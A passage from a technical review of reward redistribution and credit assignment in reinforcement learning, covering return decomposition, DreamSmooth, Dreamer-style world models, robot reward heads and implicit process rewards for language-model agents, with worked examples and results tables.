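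Uniform redistribution, which Ren and colleagues credit to Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), is simpler and does not need a sequence model. It sets the reward for a state–action pair to the average score of the stored episodes that contain it. Pairs that occur mostly in high-scoring episodes get high rewards, whether or not they caused the scores.

Ren and colleagues' randomized return decomposition lies between uniform redistribution and the least-squares fit described earlier. Least squares has to add up the predicted rewards for all H steps of an episode to use a single score, which is expensive when H is 1,000. Ren and colleagues instead sample K steps at random, scale up their sum, and minimize

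average of ( R − (H/K) · [sum of r̂ over the K sampled steps] )².

The scaled sum equals the full sum on average, but it varies with the sample. The expected squared error of such an estimate is the squared error of its mean plus its variance, so the loss splits into two parts:

L(r̂) + average of H² · Var(r̂) · (1/K) · (1 − (K−1)/(H−1)).

L(r̂) is the original least-squares loss, and Var(r̂) is the variance of the predicted rewards within an episode, so sampling adds a penalty on uneven rewards. The penalty disappears when K = H. When K = 1, every step has to predict the whole return alone, and the best solution is uniform redistribution divided by H, provided all episodes have the same length. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the weight on the variance falls from 1,000,000 at K = 1 to about 14,600 at K = 64.

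The effect can be calculated exactly for the corridor task. Suppose the agent turns at random and the model receives the colour of the light at every step.

| K | Predicted return, matching turn | Predicted return, wrong turn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The difference is always K/H, so in a corridor of 1,000 steps with K = 64, it would be only 0.064. The matching turn still gets the higher reward, but the penalty makes a single decisive step look far less important than it is. The penalty does little harm when a robot earns its reward evenly over the whole episode.

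### Robots that receive their reward at the end

Most later experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks include making simulated robots walk and run. These tasks normally give a reward at every step. The experimenters hide those rewards and give the agent their sum when the episode ends.

Ren and colleagues ran such tasks for up to 1,000 steps, with 30 runs per method. They trained policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), which can reuse old episodes, and set K to 64. Their method generally learned faster and reached higher returns than uniform redistribution, RUDDER and two methods that learn auxiliary rewards in other ways. They attribute part of its advantage over RUDDER to the fact that RUDDER requires fresh episodes from the current policy.

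In most tasks, keeping the variance penalty worked better than subtracting it and minimizing only the least-squares loss. Ren and colleagues also tried values of K from 1 to 128. Larger values generally worked better, but increasing K beyond 64 helped noticeably only in HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot runs forward. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so they are the longest on average.

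Xiao and Yu tested their Gaussian-process method on four of these tasks, with five runs each. It did better than SAC alone, uniform redistribution and randomized return decomposition in all four, with the largest gain in HalfCheetah. The smoothest kernel worked best in three tasks but worst in Walker2d, perhaps because that robot's rewards change abruptly. The method also needs a lot of computation, because the amount per episode grows with the cube of the episode's length.

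The choice of tasks favours the method. Xiao and Yu say that they evaluated only these four because not all MuJoCo tasks suit a model of correlations between state–action pairs. As evidence of such correlations, they show that consecutive per-step rewards are similar, but the experiment hides those rewards from the agent, so someone with only episode scores could not make this check before choosing a kernel. *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent*, an earlier paper, tested Gaussian processes on a grid world and eight Atari games. In seven of the nine, a policy trained on the inferred rewards did at least as well as one trained on the real immediate rewards.

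*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose the reward model's inputs. Given a description of the task and the state variables, GPT-4o writes a program that converts each state and action into a few numbers, such as a robot's height or how safely it moves. A small neural network, fitted to the episode scores by least squares, maps these numbers to a reward. GPT-4o first writes several candidate programs and combines them into a better one. The system then runs this program on sample states and returns any error messages to GPT-4o until the program works. Without this check, at most 40 per cent of the programs ran in the four tasks reported.

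For a humanoid robot that must stand up, the programs reduced 376 state variables to an average of 5.6 numbers. The average correlation with the true per-step reward rose from 0.20 for the original variables to 0.49 for the new ones. Over five seeds, the method did better than earlier return-decomposition methods on four MuJoCo tasks and on six tasks with teams of 6 to 30 agents. In some tasks it also did better than training on the true per-step rewards. Qu and colleagues suggest that the programs capture useful factors, such as stability, that the true reward omits.

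However, the MuJoCo tasks come from a public library that documents their reward functions, and GPT-4o may have seen them during training. Some of the gain could therefore come from recalling the hidden reward instead of inferring it from the scores, and that part would not carry over to an unfamiliar task.

### Which methods keep the total

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward from an outcome back to the events that explain it, and then to the events that explain those, without changing the total reward. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome under a baseline policy. If the baseline policy is fixed, subtracting its outcome lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

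| Method | Total of the new rewards in each episode |
|---|---|
| RUDDER with its final correction | True score |
| *Beyond Temporal Proximity* | True score |
| *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* | True score minus a baseline score |
| Uniform redistribution | Generally not the true score |
| Randomized return decomposition | Approximate, and the penalty adds error |
| Gaussian-process and language-model methods | True score only where the model fits exactly |

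Changing an episode's total reward can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot can finish a task in 2 steps for a score of 1, or take a 10-step detour for a score of 0.5, and the two routes share no steps. Uniform redistribution in its original form gives each step the average score of the episodes that contain it. The short route totals 2 × 1 = 2 and the detour totals 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the robot learns to take the detour. Dividing by the episode's length restores the correct totals here. Ren and colleagues call this length factor a minor difference between the two formulas, which is reasonable when all episodes are equally long but not when their lengths differ.

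*RREDCoT* (2026), which redistributes rewards over a language model's reasoning, makes a similar point that when an answer's score is split among its tokens (pieces of text), the weights have to sum to 1. The paper notes that several variants of GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, break this rule, which changes the optimal policy. For example, if the weights sum to 2 for long answers and 1 for short ones, a long answer with a score of 0.6 counts for more than a short one with a score of 1.

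When an agent trains each action only on that action's share of the score, the shares must go to the right actions as well as add up to the total. If the first of two actions determines the score but the second receives all the credit, the total is correct but the agent gets no signal about the first action. An agent that also counts later rewards avoids this problem. RUDDER's shortcut of averaging only immediate rewards is valid when the redistribution is ideal. Otherwise, it needs a correction for expected future rewards.

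The equivalence also requires undiscounted totals, but Ren and colleagues train with a discount factor of 0.99. At step 1, a reward due at step 1,000 is therefore discounted to about 0.00004 of its original value. Moving that reward earlier greatly increases its discounted value, which may partly explain why redistribution helps so much in these tasks.

### When the score is not a sum

When an experiment hides a per-step reward and gives the agent only the sum, an additive model is guaranteed to be able to fit the scores perfectly. This favours methods that assume the score is a sum, including randomized return decomposition, the Gaussian-process method and the language-model method. Ren and colleagues state this assumption and give examples where it is natural, such as the distance a robot runs or the number of products made. But success at the end of a real task often depends on a combination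 of actions.

Suppose a robot can load a part and then run a press. Running the press subtracts 0.6 from the episode's score. If the robot loaded the part, the press also makes a product that adds 1. The robot's camera doesn't show whether the part is in place. In the data, the robot takes each action independently with probability ½. The table compares a least-squares additive model with RUDDER's predictions, assuming its network has learned them perfectly.

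| Episode | True return | Additive model | RUDDER: start → after loading decision → after pressing decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither action | 0 | −0.25 | −0.05 → −0.30 → 0 |
| Load only | 0 | 0.25 | −0.05 → 0.20 → 0 |
| Press only | −0.6 | −0.35 | −0.05 → −0.30 → −0.60 |
| Load and press | 0.4 | 0.15 | −0.05 → 0.20 → 0.40 |

The additive model assigns +0.5 to loading and −0.1 to pressing. An agent that optimizes it loads the part and never runs the press, so its true return is 0 instead of 0.4. RUDDER assigns pressing +0.2 if the robot loaded the part and −0.3 if it did not, and its totals are correct in all four cases.

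As with the key and the lamp, refitting on new episodes can correct the additive model. If the robot now always loads the part but still presses occasionally, the new episodes show that pressing adds 0.4. Adding "part loaded" to the state would also solve the problem, because the model could then give pressing a different reward depending on whether the part is loaded. The combination lock is an extreme version of this problem.

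The MuJoCo experiments don't test this weakness. They also give the agent the robot's physical state, so they provide little evidence about hidden causes. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) has two tests whose scores are not hidden sums of this kind. In the first, an agent sees one of four brands of watch and decides whether to repair it. The agent receives the sale price 50 steps later, minus transport costs if it repaired the watch. Repairing gains about 3.5 on average for two brands and loses about 1.5 for the others, while the transport costs are random, with a standard deviation of about 11.

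Selvakumar's method uses statistical tests to find which parts of the state the agent's actions affect, then averages the full return for each relevant situation and action. Over 20 seeds, it needed an average of 1,532 episodes to make 95 per cent of its decisions correctly, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. Both methods succeeded with every seed, so RUDDER can handle this interaction between the decision and the later costs.

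The lack of a simple baseline weakens the comparison. Only the first decision matters, so Selvakumar's method needs just eight averages, one for each brand and action. A table of average returns at the first step would contain the same eight numbers, but the experiment does not test one. The settings also probably explain why 19 of the 20 runs finished within a narrow range of 1,196 to 1,221 episodes, since they require at least 60 trials of each action for each brand and measure success over a window of 750 episodes.

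The second test uses AppWorld, a partially observed benchmark of simulated apps in which a language-model agent completes tasks by writing code and reading the output. The standard method in this experiment gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, the attempt's score minus the average score of other attempts at the same task. Selvakumar's version gives more weight to turns that changed something in the apps and whose output resembles the final observation. The weights average 1 over the attempt, which preserves the overall scale of the training signal but does not guarantee the same optimal policy.

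At the last training step, 17 of 48 attempts (35 per cent) succeeded with equal weights and 22 of 48 (46 per cent) with the new ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Success rose from 19 to 50 per cent on medium tasks but fell from 58 to 50 per cent on easy ones, and neither agent solved any of the hardest tasks. Selvakumar trained each agent only once because of limited computing power, and describes the result as a demonstration rather than a confirmation.

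## Experiments with agents that train inside a learned world model

The redistribution methods train a policy on real episodes with altered rewards. An agent such as Dreamer instead trains its policy on episodes that its world model generates, using only predicted rewards.

### How a Dreamer-type agent learns

As Zidan, Pan and colleagues explain in *World Models* (2026), a world model for a partially observed environment has to infer the state from the agent's history. Dreamer uses a latent state, a vector of numbers that summarizes what the agent has observed and done. Training then repeats five steps:

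1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards.
2. It fits the world model to the stored sequences. An encoder converts the history into a latent state, a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and a small network called the reward head predicts the reward from the latent state.
3. Starting from stored moments, it imagines rollouts. The policy picks an action, the dynamics model supplies the next latent state, and this continues for a fixed number of steps, often 15, without any new observations.
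4. The reward head scores every imagined step.
5. The critic, a network that estimates the value function, learns to predict the discounted sum of these scores. The policy learns to prefer actions that lead to more than the critic expected.

The critic's training target for an imagined step is

R_t = r̂_t + γ · [(1 − λ) · v_(t+1) + λ · R_(t+1)],

where r̂_t is the predicted reward, v is the critic's own estimate, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how far the target relies on the rest of the rollout instead of on the critic. At the end of the rollout, the critic's estimate replaces the rewards that the agent did not imagine. An agent can therefore learn about rewards more than 15 steps away, but only through a critic that has itself learned from predicted rewards.

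### Where a reward error enters

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates two sources of error in an imagined reward. The reward head can be wrong about a correct latent state, or the latent state can drift away from the true one, so that the head scores the wrong situation. The resulting bound has the form

reward error ≤ ε + L · (error in the latent state),

where ε is the head's largest error on correct inputs and L limits how fast its output changes with its input. If L is 1 and the latent error grows by 0.01 per step, drift can add at most 0.15 to the total reward over 5 steps, but 1.2 over 15. A model that is accurate one step ahead can therefore still mislead the agent over a long rollout.

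The critic can also magnify small errors. Hafner and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.997 in Dreamer 4, so the value of a constant reward is 1/(1 − 0.997), or about 333, times the reward. If the reward head overestimates the reward by 0.01 at every step in some situation and the agent can stay there, the critic overestimates the situation's value by about 3.3, which is more than the agent would get from three real rewards of 1.

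TD-MPC is less exposed to errors in the reward head because it learns its Q-function from real rewards. The same overestimate adds at most 0.05 to the score of a five-step plan. However, if the head misses a reward within those five steps, a plan that earns the reward can score no higher than one that does not.

### DreamSmooth and the missing rewards

Lee and colleagues isolated reward prediction as a cause of failure by plotting DreamerV3's predicted rewards against the real ones in four environments with rare, large rewards. In RoboDesk, a simulated arm completes three tasks in order and earns 300 for each, on top of per-step rewards that typically range from 0 to 10. In Hand, a simulated hand turns a block to a series of orientations. In Earthmoving, a wheel loader picks up rocks and dumps them into a truck. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game that gives a reward of 1 the first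 time the agent reaches each of 22 achievements.

The reward head missed many of the large rewards, and the policies failed at the steps that earn them. In RoboDesk, the head did not reliably detect the completion of the second task, and the agent got stuck after the first. In Earthmoving, it missed successful dumps, and the loader often dropped its rocks outside the truck. The head missed rewards partly because the cameras don't show the exact moment of success. But it also missed most rewards in Crafter, which Lee and colleagues describe as deterministic and fully observable.

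Their explanation is that squared loss favours predicting no reward over confidently predicting one at slightly the wrong time. Suppose an episode contains a single reward of 1. A model that predicts it one step late is wrong by 1 at two steps, for a total squared error of 2. Predicting 0 throughout gives a total of only 1, because the model is wrong at just one step.

A flexible model could still do better by hedging. If a reward of 1 is equally likely to arrive at any of k steps, predicting 1/k at each step gives the right total reward and an expected squared error, summed over the steps, of 1 − 1/k. But for k = 10 the error is 0.9, compared with 1 for predicting zero at every step, so learning to hedge lowers the training loss by only 10%.

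This arithmetic doesn't apply exactly to DreamerV3, whose reward head outputs a probability for each possible reward. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried squared and absolute errors in RoboDesk, and the problem remained with both. Absolute error made the agent much worse, probably because it is lowest when the head predicts the median reward. At any step where the large reward is less likely than not, the median is one of the ordinary small rewards.

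They also tested two other explanations in RoboDesk:

- The head may see too few rewards. When half of the training samples were guaranteed to contain a sparse reward, the agent did better than before, but it still learned more slowly than with the smoothing method described below. Imbalanced data are therefore only part of the cause.
- The head may be too small. Enlarging it from 4 layers of 768 units to 6 layers of 1,280 made almost no difference.

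### Smoothing the rewards

In *DreamSmooth*, the agent spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before storing the episode, without changing the total. For example, it might spread a reward of 1 evenly over nine steps, so that each gets 1/9. The reward head then learns to predict the smoothed rewards.

| Prediction | Squared error with the original reward | Squared error with the smoothed reward |
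|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Same shape, one step late | 2 | 0.02 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.11 |

When rewards are spread over neighboring time steps, a prediction with slightly wrong timing is penalized much less than predicting no reward. Lee and colleagues tested an even spread, a Gaussian spread, and an exponential average that only moves reward to later steps. With DreamerV3, the even and Gaussian versions clearly improved both learning speed and final performance in RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving, over three seeds each. Smoothing made little difference on 7 standard control tasks and 6 Atari games, where rewards are easier to predict.

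Smoothing also improved TD-MPC in the Hand task, but this is weaker evidence about the reward head. The agent never received the original rewards, so its Q-function also learned from smoothed ones, which may explain some of the gain.

In Crafter, smoothing improved reward prediction for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached. A prediction counts as a success when it exceeds half of the target, and half of a smoothed reward is easier to exceed than half of 1. The measure also ignores false positives, which are rewards that the head predicts when nothing has happened.

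False positives probably explain why better detection did not help. With the even and bell-shaped versions, the agent scored worse in Crafter than unmodified DreamerV3. Lee and colleagues then compared three even spreads. Moving reward only to later steps worked best, followed by spreading it in both directions, then moving it only to earlier steps. The two versions that moved any reward earlier also produced more false positives.

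Spreading a reward symmetrically over nine steps places four ninths of it before the event, so the reward head has to predict that part from situations where the event hasn't happened yet. If most stored episodes that reach such a situation go on to succeed, an imagined agent can approach the goal, turn back and still collect some predicted reward. Lee and colleagues prove that moving reward only to later steps preserves the optimal policy if the state includes the history. They have no equivalent guarantee for a reward model that must anticipate events, because its correct prediction depends on what the policy will do next.

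### A memory that moves with the imagined agent

Smoothing cannot supply information the reward head lacks. Suppose a robot remembers a target behind it. As the robot turns and walks in imagination, the target's relative direction and distance change, but no new image arrives to correct the robot's memory. *Perception into Imagination* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an explicit memory, called executable perceptual memory, that the agent updates during imagined rollouts.

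Their main tests use Memory Maze, where an agent with a first-person view has to reach a series of coloured targets. The memory works as follows:

- A landmark detector and a motion estimator track where the agent is and where it has seen each target. Li and colleagues train these networks beforehand with labels from the simulator, then freeze them.
- A read-out of five numbers describes the current target: whether its position is known, the sine and cosine of its direction, the logarithm of its distance, and the logarithm of the time since the agent last saw it.
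- During imagination, a small network predicts how far each action moves and turns the agent. Ordinary geometry then updates the target's direction and distance.
- The policy, critic and reward head all receive the updated read-out, together with DreamerV3's usual latent state.

Li and colleagues also change how they train the reward head. When the agent reaches a target, it receives a reward and the goal switches, so the memory after that step already describes the next target. They therefore pair each reward with the updated position of the target the agent just reached.

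The second change is open-loop training. Starting from a stored moment, the world model runs for 15 steps on the actions the agent took, without receiving the images that followed. The head then learns to predict the rewards the agent received. This trains it on latent states with the kind of drift that occurs in imagination.

### The six versions

The experiment compares six agents with the same number of parameters. All receive the memory as part of each real observation. They differ in which networks also receive it directly during imagination, and in whether the agent updates it then or holds it fixed. The table shows average returns after 1 million interactions in Memory Maze and 2 million in MiniWorld, a similar maze with different graphics and movement.

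| Memory for policy and critic | Memory for reward head | Open-loop training | Maze 9 × 9 | Maze 13 × 13 | MiniWorld 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Yes | 17.32 | 14.18 | 20.74 |
| Fixed | None | Yes | 17.18 | – | 18.52 |
| Fixed | Fixed | Yes | 12.08 | – | 3.37 |
| Updated | None | No | 19.12 | 23.37 | 18.09 |
| Updated | None | Yes | 19.69 | 18.98 | 20.83 |
| Updated | Updated | Yes | 25.20 | 30.37 | 21.83 |

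On the larger maze, the full method reached 30.37, compared with 23.37 when only the policy and critic received the updated memory and 14.18 when the memory was available only through observations. The gain of 7.00 over the policy-and-critic version has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.80 to 10.21, and the gain was positive in all six pairs of training runs.

That comparison changes both the reward head's inputs and its training. When both versions used open-loop training, giving the head the memory added 11.39 to the return on the larger maze and 5.51 on the smaller one. Part of the 11.39 gain makes up for a loss, because open-loop training without this memory lowered the return by 4.39 on the larger maze. Li and colleagues did not test the memory in the reward head without open-loop training, so the results don't show whether the memory would be enough by itself. In MiniWorld, giving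 the head the memory added only 1.00, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

### Better prediction of remembered rewards

To check whether the memory affected the predicted rewards, Li and colleagues ran the world models forward from recorded moments and compared the predicted reward around the agent's first arrival at a target with the predicted reward at other times. A larger difference means the reward head predicts the arrival more clearly. In the smaller maze, adding the memory to the head raised the difference from 0.154 to 0.587 for targets that were out of view at the start. The difference rose less for visible targets, from 0.482 to 0.679.

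The test of remembered targets includes only cases where the model's updated memory correctly predicted the arrival. It therefore measures whether the head uses the memory when it is correct, but doesn't measure how often that happens. In MiniWorld, the score for remembered targets rose from 0.447 to 0.787, but the return barely improved. As in Crafter, better reward prediction did not reliably produce a better policy.

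### The harm from a fixed memory

Giving the reward head a memory that stayed fixed during imagination was worse than giving it no memory. Compared with the version in which only the policy and critic received the fixed memory, the return fell by 5.10 in the smaller Memory Maze and by 15.15 in MiniWorld (from 18.52 to 3.37). It fell in all twelve pairs of runs in both environments.

A likely reason is that the head learns from real transitions that a nearby target means a reward. If the read-out is fixed at "nearby", the head can keep predicting rewards for imagined steps after the agent has walked away, and if it is fixed at "far away", the head may predict no reward when the agent reaches the target. The critic then trains on these incorrect predictions.

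The anticipation score did not reveal the problem. In MiniWorld, it was slightly higher with the fixed memory in the head than without it, 0.290 against 0.222. The score comes from recorded episodes of other agents, so it does not cover the situations a policy reaches when it optimizes the faulty predictions.

Unmodified DreamerV3 reached 2.90 on the larger maze, but using the memory in the reward head explains only part of the full method's advantage. The full method also benefits from detectors trained on simulator labels, and the interaction counts exclude the data for those detectors. In separate experiments, the version with memory only in the policy and critic reached 23.37 with a network that corrects the agent's estimated heading and 11.17 without it.

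The card-matching game Concentration provides a simpler test of whether imagined episodes should preserve what the agent has seen. Li and colleagues trained policies in a simulator that followed the game's rules and filled in the unknown cards at random. Training in the real game gave 0.53. Policies trained in the simulator averaged 0.44 in the real game when the simulator kept the cards the agent had already seen, and 0.12 when it redrew those cards too. The simulator computed rewards from the rules, so this difference comes from imagined states that contradict the agent's memory, not from a faulty reward head.

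### Dreamer 4: a reward head trained on recordings

The agents above can correct a reward head by collecting new rewards from the environment. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without this option. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no contact with the game during training. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond.

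The recordings include logs of game events, which Hafner and colleagues converted into rewards of 0 or 1 for 20 tasks. At each step, the reward head predicts the rewards for that step and the next eight, so each rare reward is a training target several times. To provide more examples, half of the training sequences come from parts of the recordings in which a player completed a task.

The dynamics model trains only on the other half, which is a uniform sample. If it also trained on the selected successes, it would overestimate how often players succeed and produce what Hafner and colleagues call "optimistic generations". They also hide the current task from the dynamics model, so that only the agent's actions, not its goal, can directly change the predicted future.

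The policy first learns to imitate the players and then trains on imagined rollouts with rewards from the reward head. A penalty keeps it close to the imitation policy. This limits how far it can move into situations that the recordings do not cover, where the dynamics model and the reward head have little training data.

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long test episodes and made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent. An agent built by fine-tuning the vision-language model Gemma 3 to imitate the players made the pickaxe in 11 per cent. Training in imagination also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, and the gains were larger for harder milestones. A reward head fitted to sparse recorded labels can therefore be accurate enough to improve a policy that receives no real rewards during training.

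However, a fixed sequence of prompts specifies which task the agent should attempt next, so the reward head only has to detect when that task is complete, rather than solve credit assignment over the whole episode. The world model also has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, which is too short for a reward that depends on something the agent saw a minute earlier and can no longer see.

### Hallucination in world models

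Dreamer 4's world model also makes mistakes in predicting the game. When a person tried to complete 16 tasks by playing inside it, 14 worked, but items in the inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied such errors in a smaller model of the same design, trained on 200 simulated control tasks. They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen, and describe three forms:

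- In perceptual hallucination, the model misrepresents the current image. For example, it may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from its training data. The agent would then plan a route through the wrong maze.
- In action-marginalized hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action, so the agent cannot learn which action earns a reward.
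- In scene-diverging hallucination, an impossible event occurs during a rollout. In the game Pong, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang argue that poor coverage is the main cause of all three. They found more hallucination in states that were rare in the data, and built three warning signals that need no labels. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the latent state has changed. The second measures how much the prediction shifts as the model removes noise from it, and the third measures how much predictions from different random seeds disagree. Across 9,000 test sequences, the rank correlation between each signal and the quality of the predicted video had an absolute value of about 0.80.

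The next experiment tested whether better coverage reduces the errors. Sampling equally from every task, instead of mostly from tasks with long recordings, improved all three signals and the predicted videos. For ten unseen tasks, the model was fine-tuned on 50 new trajectories per task, and an agent planned with it. In the "most uncertain" method, the agent seeks out trajectories on which the first signal predicts the most hallucination.

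| New data | Average task score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| No movement | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Most uncertain trajectories | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of the above | 0.390 |

Adding data from random actions greatly improved the predicted videos but lowered the planning score, possibly because random actions seldom reach rewarding states, so the reward head learns little about them. The experiment did not test this explanation. With only three episodes per task, the smaller differences may be due to chance. Hansen and Wang also leave open whether their results hold for larger models, or for real robots with noisy sensors and partial observability.

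### Reward heads for robots

Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations. To improve them with fewer real trials, researchers train them inside video models that predict what the cameras would show. The real task provides only success or failure at the end, so researchers need a reward model to score the imagined videos.

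*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) builds the reward head into the video model and trains them together. Removing the head lowered visual alignment, a measure of how well the generated videos match real ones, by about 30 per cent. The head also judged success more accurately than Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model that was shown the generated video. Predicting rewards can therefore help a video model represent the differences that matter for success, but because the two tasks share a network, an error in its internal representation can affect both the video and the predicted reward.

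*AcceRL* (2026) uses a separate reward model that scores each frame for success. The imagined reward is the change in this score from one frame to the next, much like RUDDER's rewards. A robot therefore earns no extra reward by holding an object near the goal. However, if the model scores the final frame too high, the whole rollout can look successful. *AcceRL* cuts rollouts off after a fixed number of steps to limit drift.

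*Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) also separates the two functions. A video model predicts the images, and a progress head scores them from 0 to 1. In a successful episode of T steps, the head's training target at step t is

γ^min(T − 1 − t, K − 1),

where γ is a discount factor and K is a cut-off. The target is 1 at the last step, falls for earlier steps until it reaches a floor K steps from the end, and is 0 throughout a failed episode. A correct first move therefore gets a positive target in one episode and 0 in another, depending on what the robot did afterwards. The head learns an average over such cases, so its output is closer to a value function for the policies that collected the data than to a model of the true reward.

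Errors in the predicted video also distort the progress scores, so the method limits how much the robot learns from inaccurate predictions. At each stage, it replays stored actions in the video model and compares the predicted images and progress with the real ones. When the errors are larger, it uses shorter imagined rollouts and a smaller share of imagined data. Another network estimates the error of each imagined segment, and segments with lower estimated errors have more influence on the policy. The table shows success rates on simulated manipulation tasks, where every version after imitation had the same limit on real interaction.

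| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.2% |
| Real episodes only | 77.2% |
| Real and imagined, fixed simulator | 73.3% |
| Real and imagined, fixed simulator with trust estimates | 75.1% |
| Real and imagined, updated simulator | 76.2% |
| Real and imagined, updated simulator with trust estimates | 79.7% |

Imagined episodes helped only when the method both updated the simulator and used the trust estimates. With only one of these, the policy did worse than when it trained on real episodes alone. Policies trained on the most trusted segments also learned better than those trained on the same number of the least trusted segments, which supports the trust estimates. In 40 physical trials, the full method succeeded 32 times and a version that estimated trust from images alone succeeded 31 times, which is weak evidence that the progress head improves performance on real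 robots.

*Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a robot's original policy frozen and trains a small network to steer it. It uses a reward model only for tasks on which the world model is accurate. The reward model is a classifier that checks each imagined latent state and gives a reward of 1 if the task looks complete. The rollout ends when the classifier is more than 90 per cent confident, so the robot can't keep collecting rewards after finishing. A penalty keeps the robot's actions close to those of the original policy, because optimization could otherwise find actions that the model rewards but that fail on the robot.

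On a simulated benchmark, training on eight tasks in sequence this way raised average success from 63.7 to 74.8 per cent without new interaction. On a real robot arm, three tasks improved by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points, measured over 20 trials each.

For another set of tasks, the researchers had only A2World, a general video model that had not been trained on those tasks. They tested it without a reward model, by training some policies to imitate real demonstrations and others to imitate A2World's versions of the same demonstrations. The policies trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 74.9 per cent of trials, and those trained on A2World's versions succeeded in only 19.6 per cent. On tasks that A2World had been trained on, the two success rates differed by only a few percentage points.

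Tharwat and colleagues therefore did not train a reward model for A2World. The robot learned the new tasks from real success signals, and average success rose from 10.4 to 74.9 per cent. A2World only generated situations from earlier tasks, where a penalty kept the robot's behaviour unchanged. Without this rehearsal, the same kind of training ended at 16.9 per cent because the robot forgot each task as it learned the next. Rehearsal needs no reward and does not search for high-scoring outcomes, so it can work despite errors that would make A2World unsafe to optimize against.

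## Experiments with language-model agents rewarded at the end of a task

In each turn, a language-model agent reads the latest output from a website, program or person, writes out some reasoning, and takes an action such as a search, click or command. After the last turn it receives an outcome reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Many experiments use WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million products. The agent reads an instruction, searches, compares pages, chooses options such as size and colour, and buys a product. A program then scores the purchase by its type, attributes, options and price.

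The agent sees only part of its environment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the examples of a database the agent knows only through query results and a file system it knows only through the commands it runs. If the environment is a person, the hidden state includes what that person wants. Episodes can also be long. A WebShop episode takes about 5 to 20 turns, but in a software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

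As in the AppWorld experiment, the standard training methods (GRPO and the similar RLOO) give every token in an attempt the same advantage. If one wrong command in turn 3 ruins an attempt, training also makes the good turns in that attempt less likely.

### Reading rewards off two language models

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the text before it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use these probabilities to get a reward for every token from outcome scores alone. They start with two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference model π_ref, stays fixed. They train the other, π_φ, as the reward model, and define the reward for a token as

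r(token) = β · ln( π_φ(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) ),

where β is a positive constant. The reward is positive if the reward model considers the token more likely than the reference model does. Rewards add up, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A turn's reward is the sum over its tokens, and the total for an attempt τ, written R_φ(τ), is the sum over everything the agent wrote. Text from the environment doesn't count.

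Training needs only the outcome R, which is 0 or 1. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts the total into a predicted probability of success, and the loss is the cross-entropy

L = −[ R · ln σ(R_φ(τ)) + (1 − R) · ln(1 − σ(R_φ(τ))) ].

The trained model's ratio for each token or turn then serves as an implicit process reward, so called because nobody labels the individual steps.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the sum of the rewards up to any point equals

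β · ln( average of exp(R_φ(τ)/β) ),

where the average is over the ways the reference model could continue from there. The proof is short. exp(R_φ(τ)/β) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the agent's text. Weighting the ratio for the remaining text by π_ref gives π_φ's probabilities for the continuations, which sum to 1, so only the ratio for the text so far is left. The running total is therefore a kind of Q-function, and each reward is the change in it, much as in RUDDER. It lies between the average total over continuations, which it approaches for large β, and the highest total, which it approaches for small β.

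This Q-function describes the total that the model predicts, so it is only as accurate as that prediction. If the predicted totals were right for every possible attempt, the formula would determine every token's reward. But the agent makes only a few attempts at each task, and the loss depends only on their totals, so how credit is divided among tokens still depends on how the network generalizes, as it did with the key and the lamp.

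The formula also implies that the running total can't change when the environment responds. Whatever a website returns, the reward model's probabilities for the agent's next turn must sum to 1, so they can't all rise. If a search happens to return the right product, no token gets credit for that luck. This is sensible for training a policy, but it limits how well the total can predict the outcome when chance affects it.

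### A three-turn example

Suppose the instruction asks for a red shirt in size M, and β is 1. To keep the numbers simple, the agent has only two options in each of turns 1 and 3. Each cell shows the turn's probability under the reference model, its probability under the reward model, and the resulting reward.

| Turn | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for "red shirt": 0.2 → 0.4, reward 0.69 | Searches for "shirt": 0.8 → 0.6, reward −0.29 |
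| 2 | Opens the first result: 0.5 → 0.5, reward 0 | Opens the first result: 0.5 → 0.5, reward 0 |
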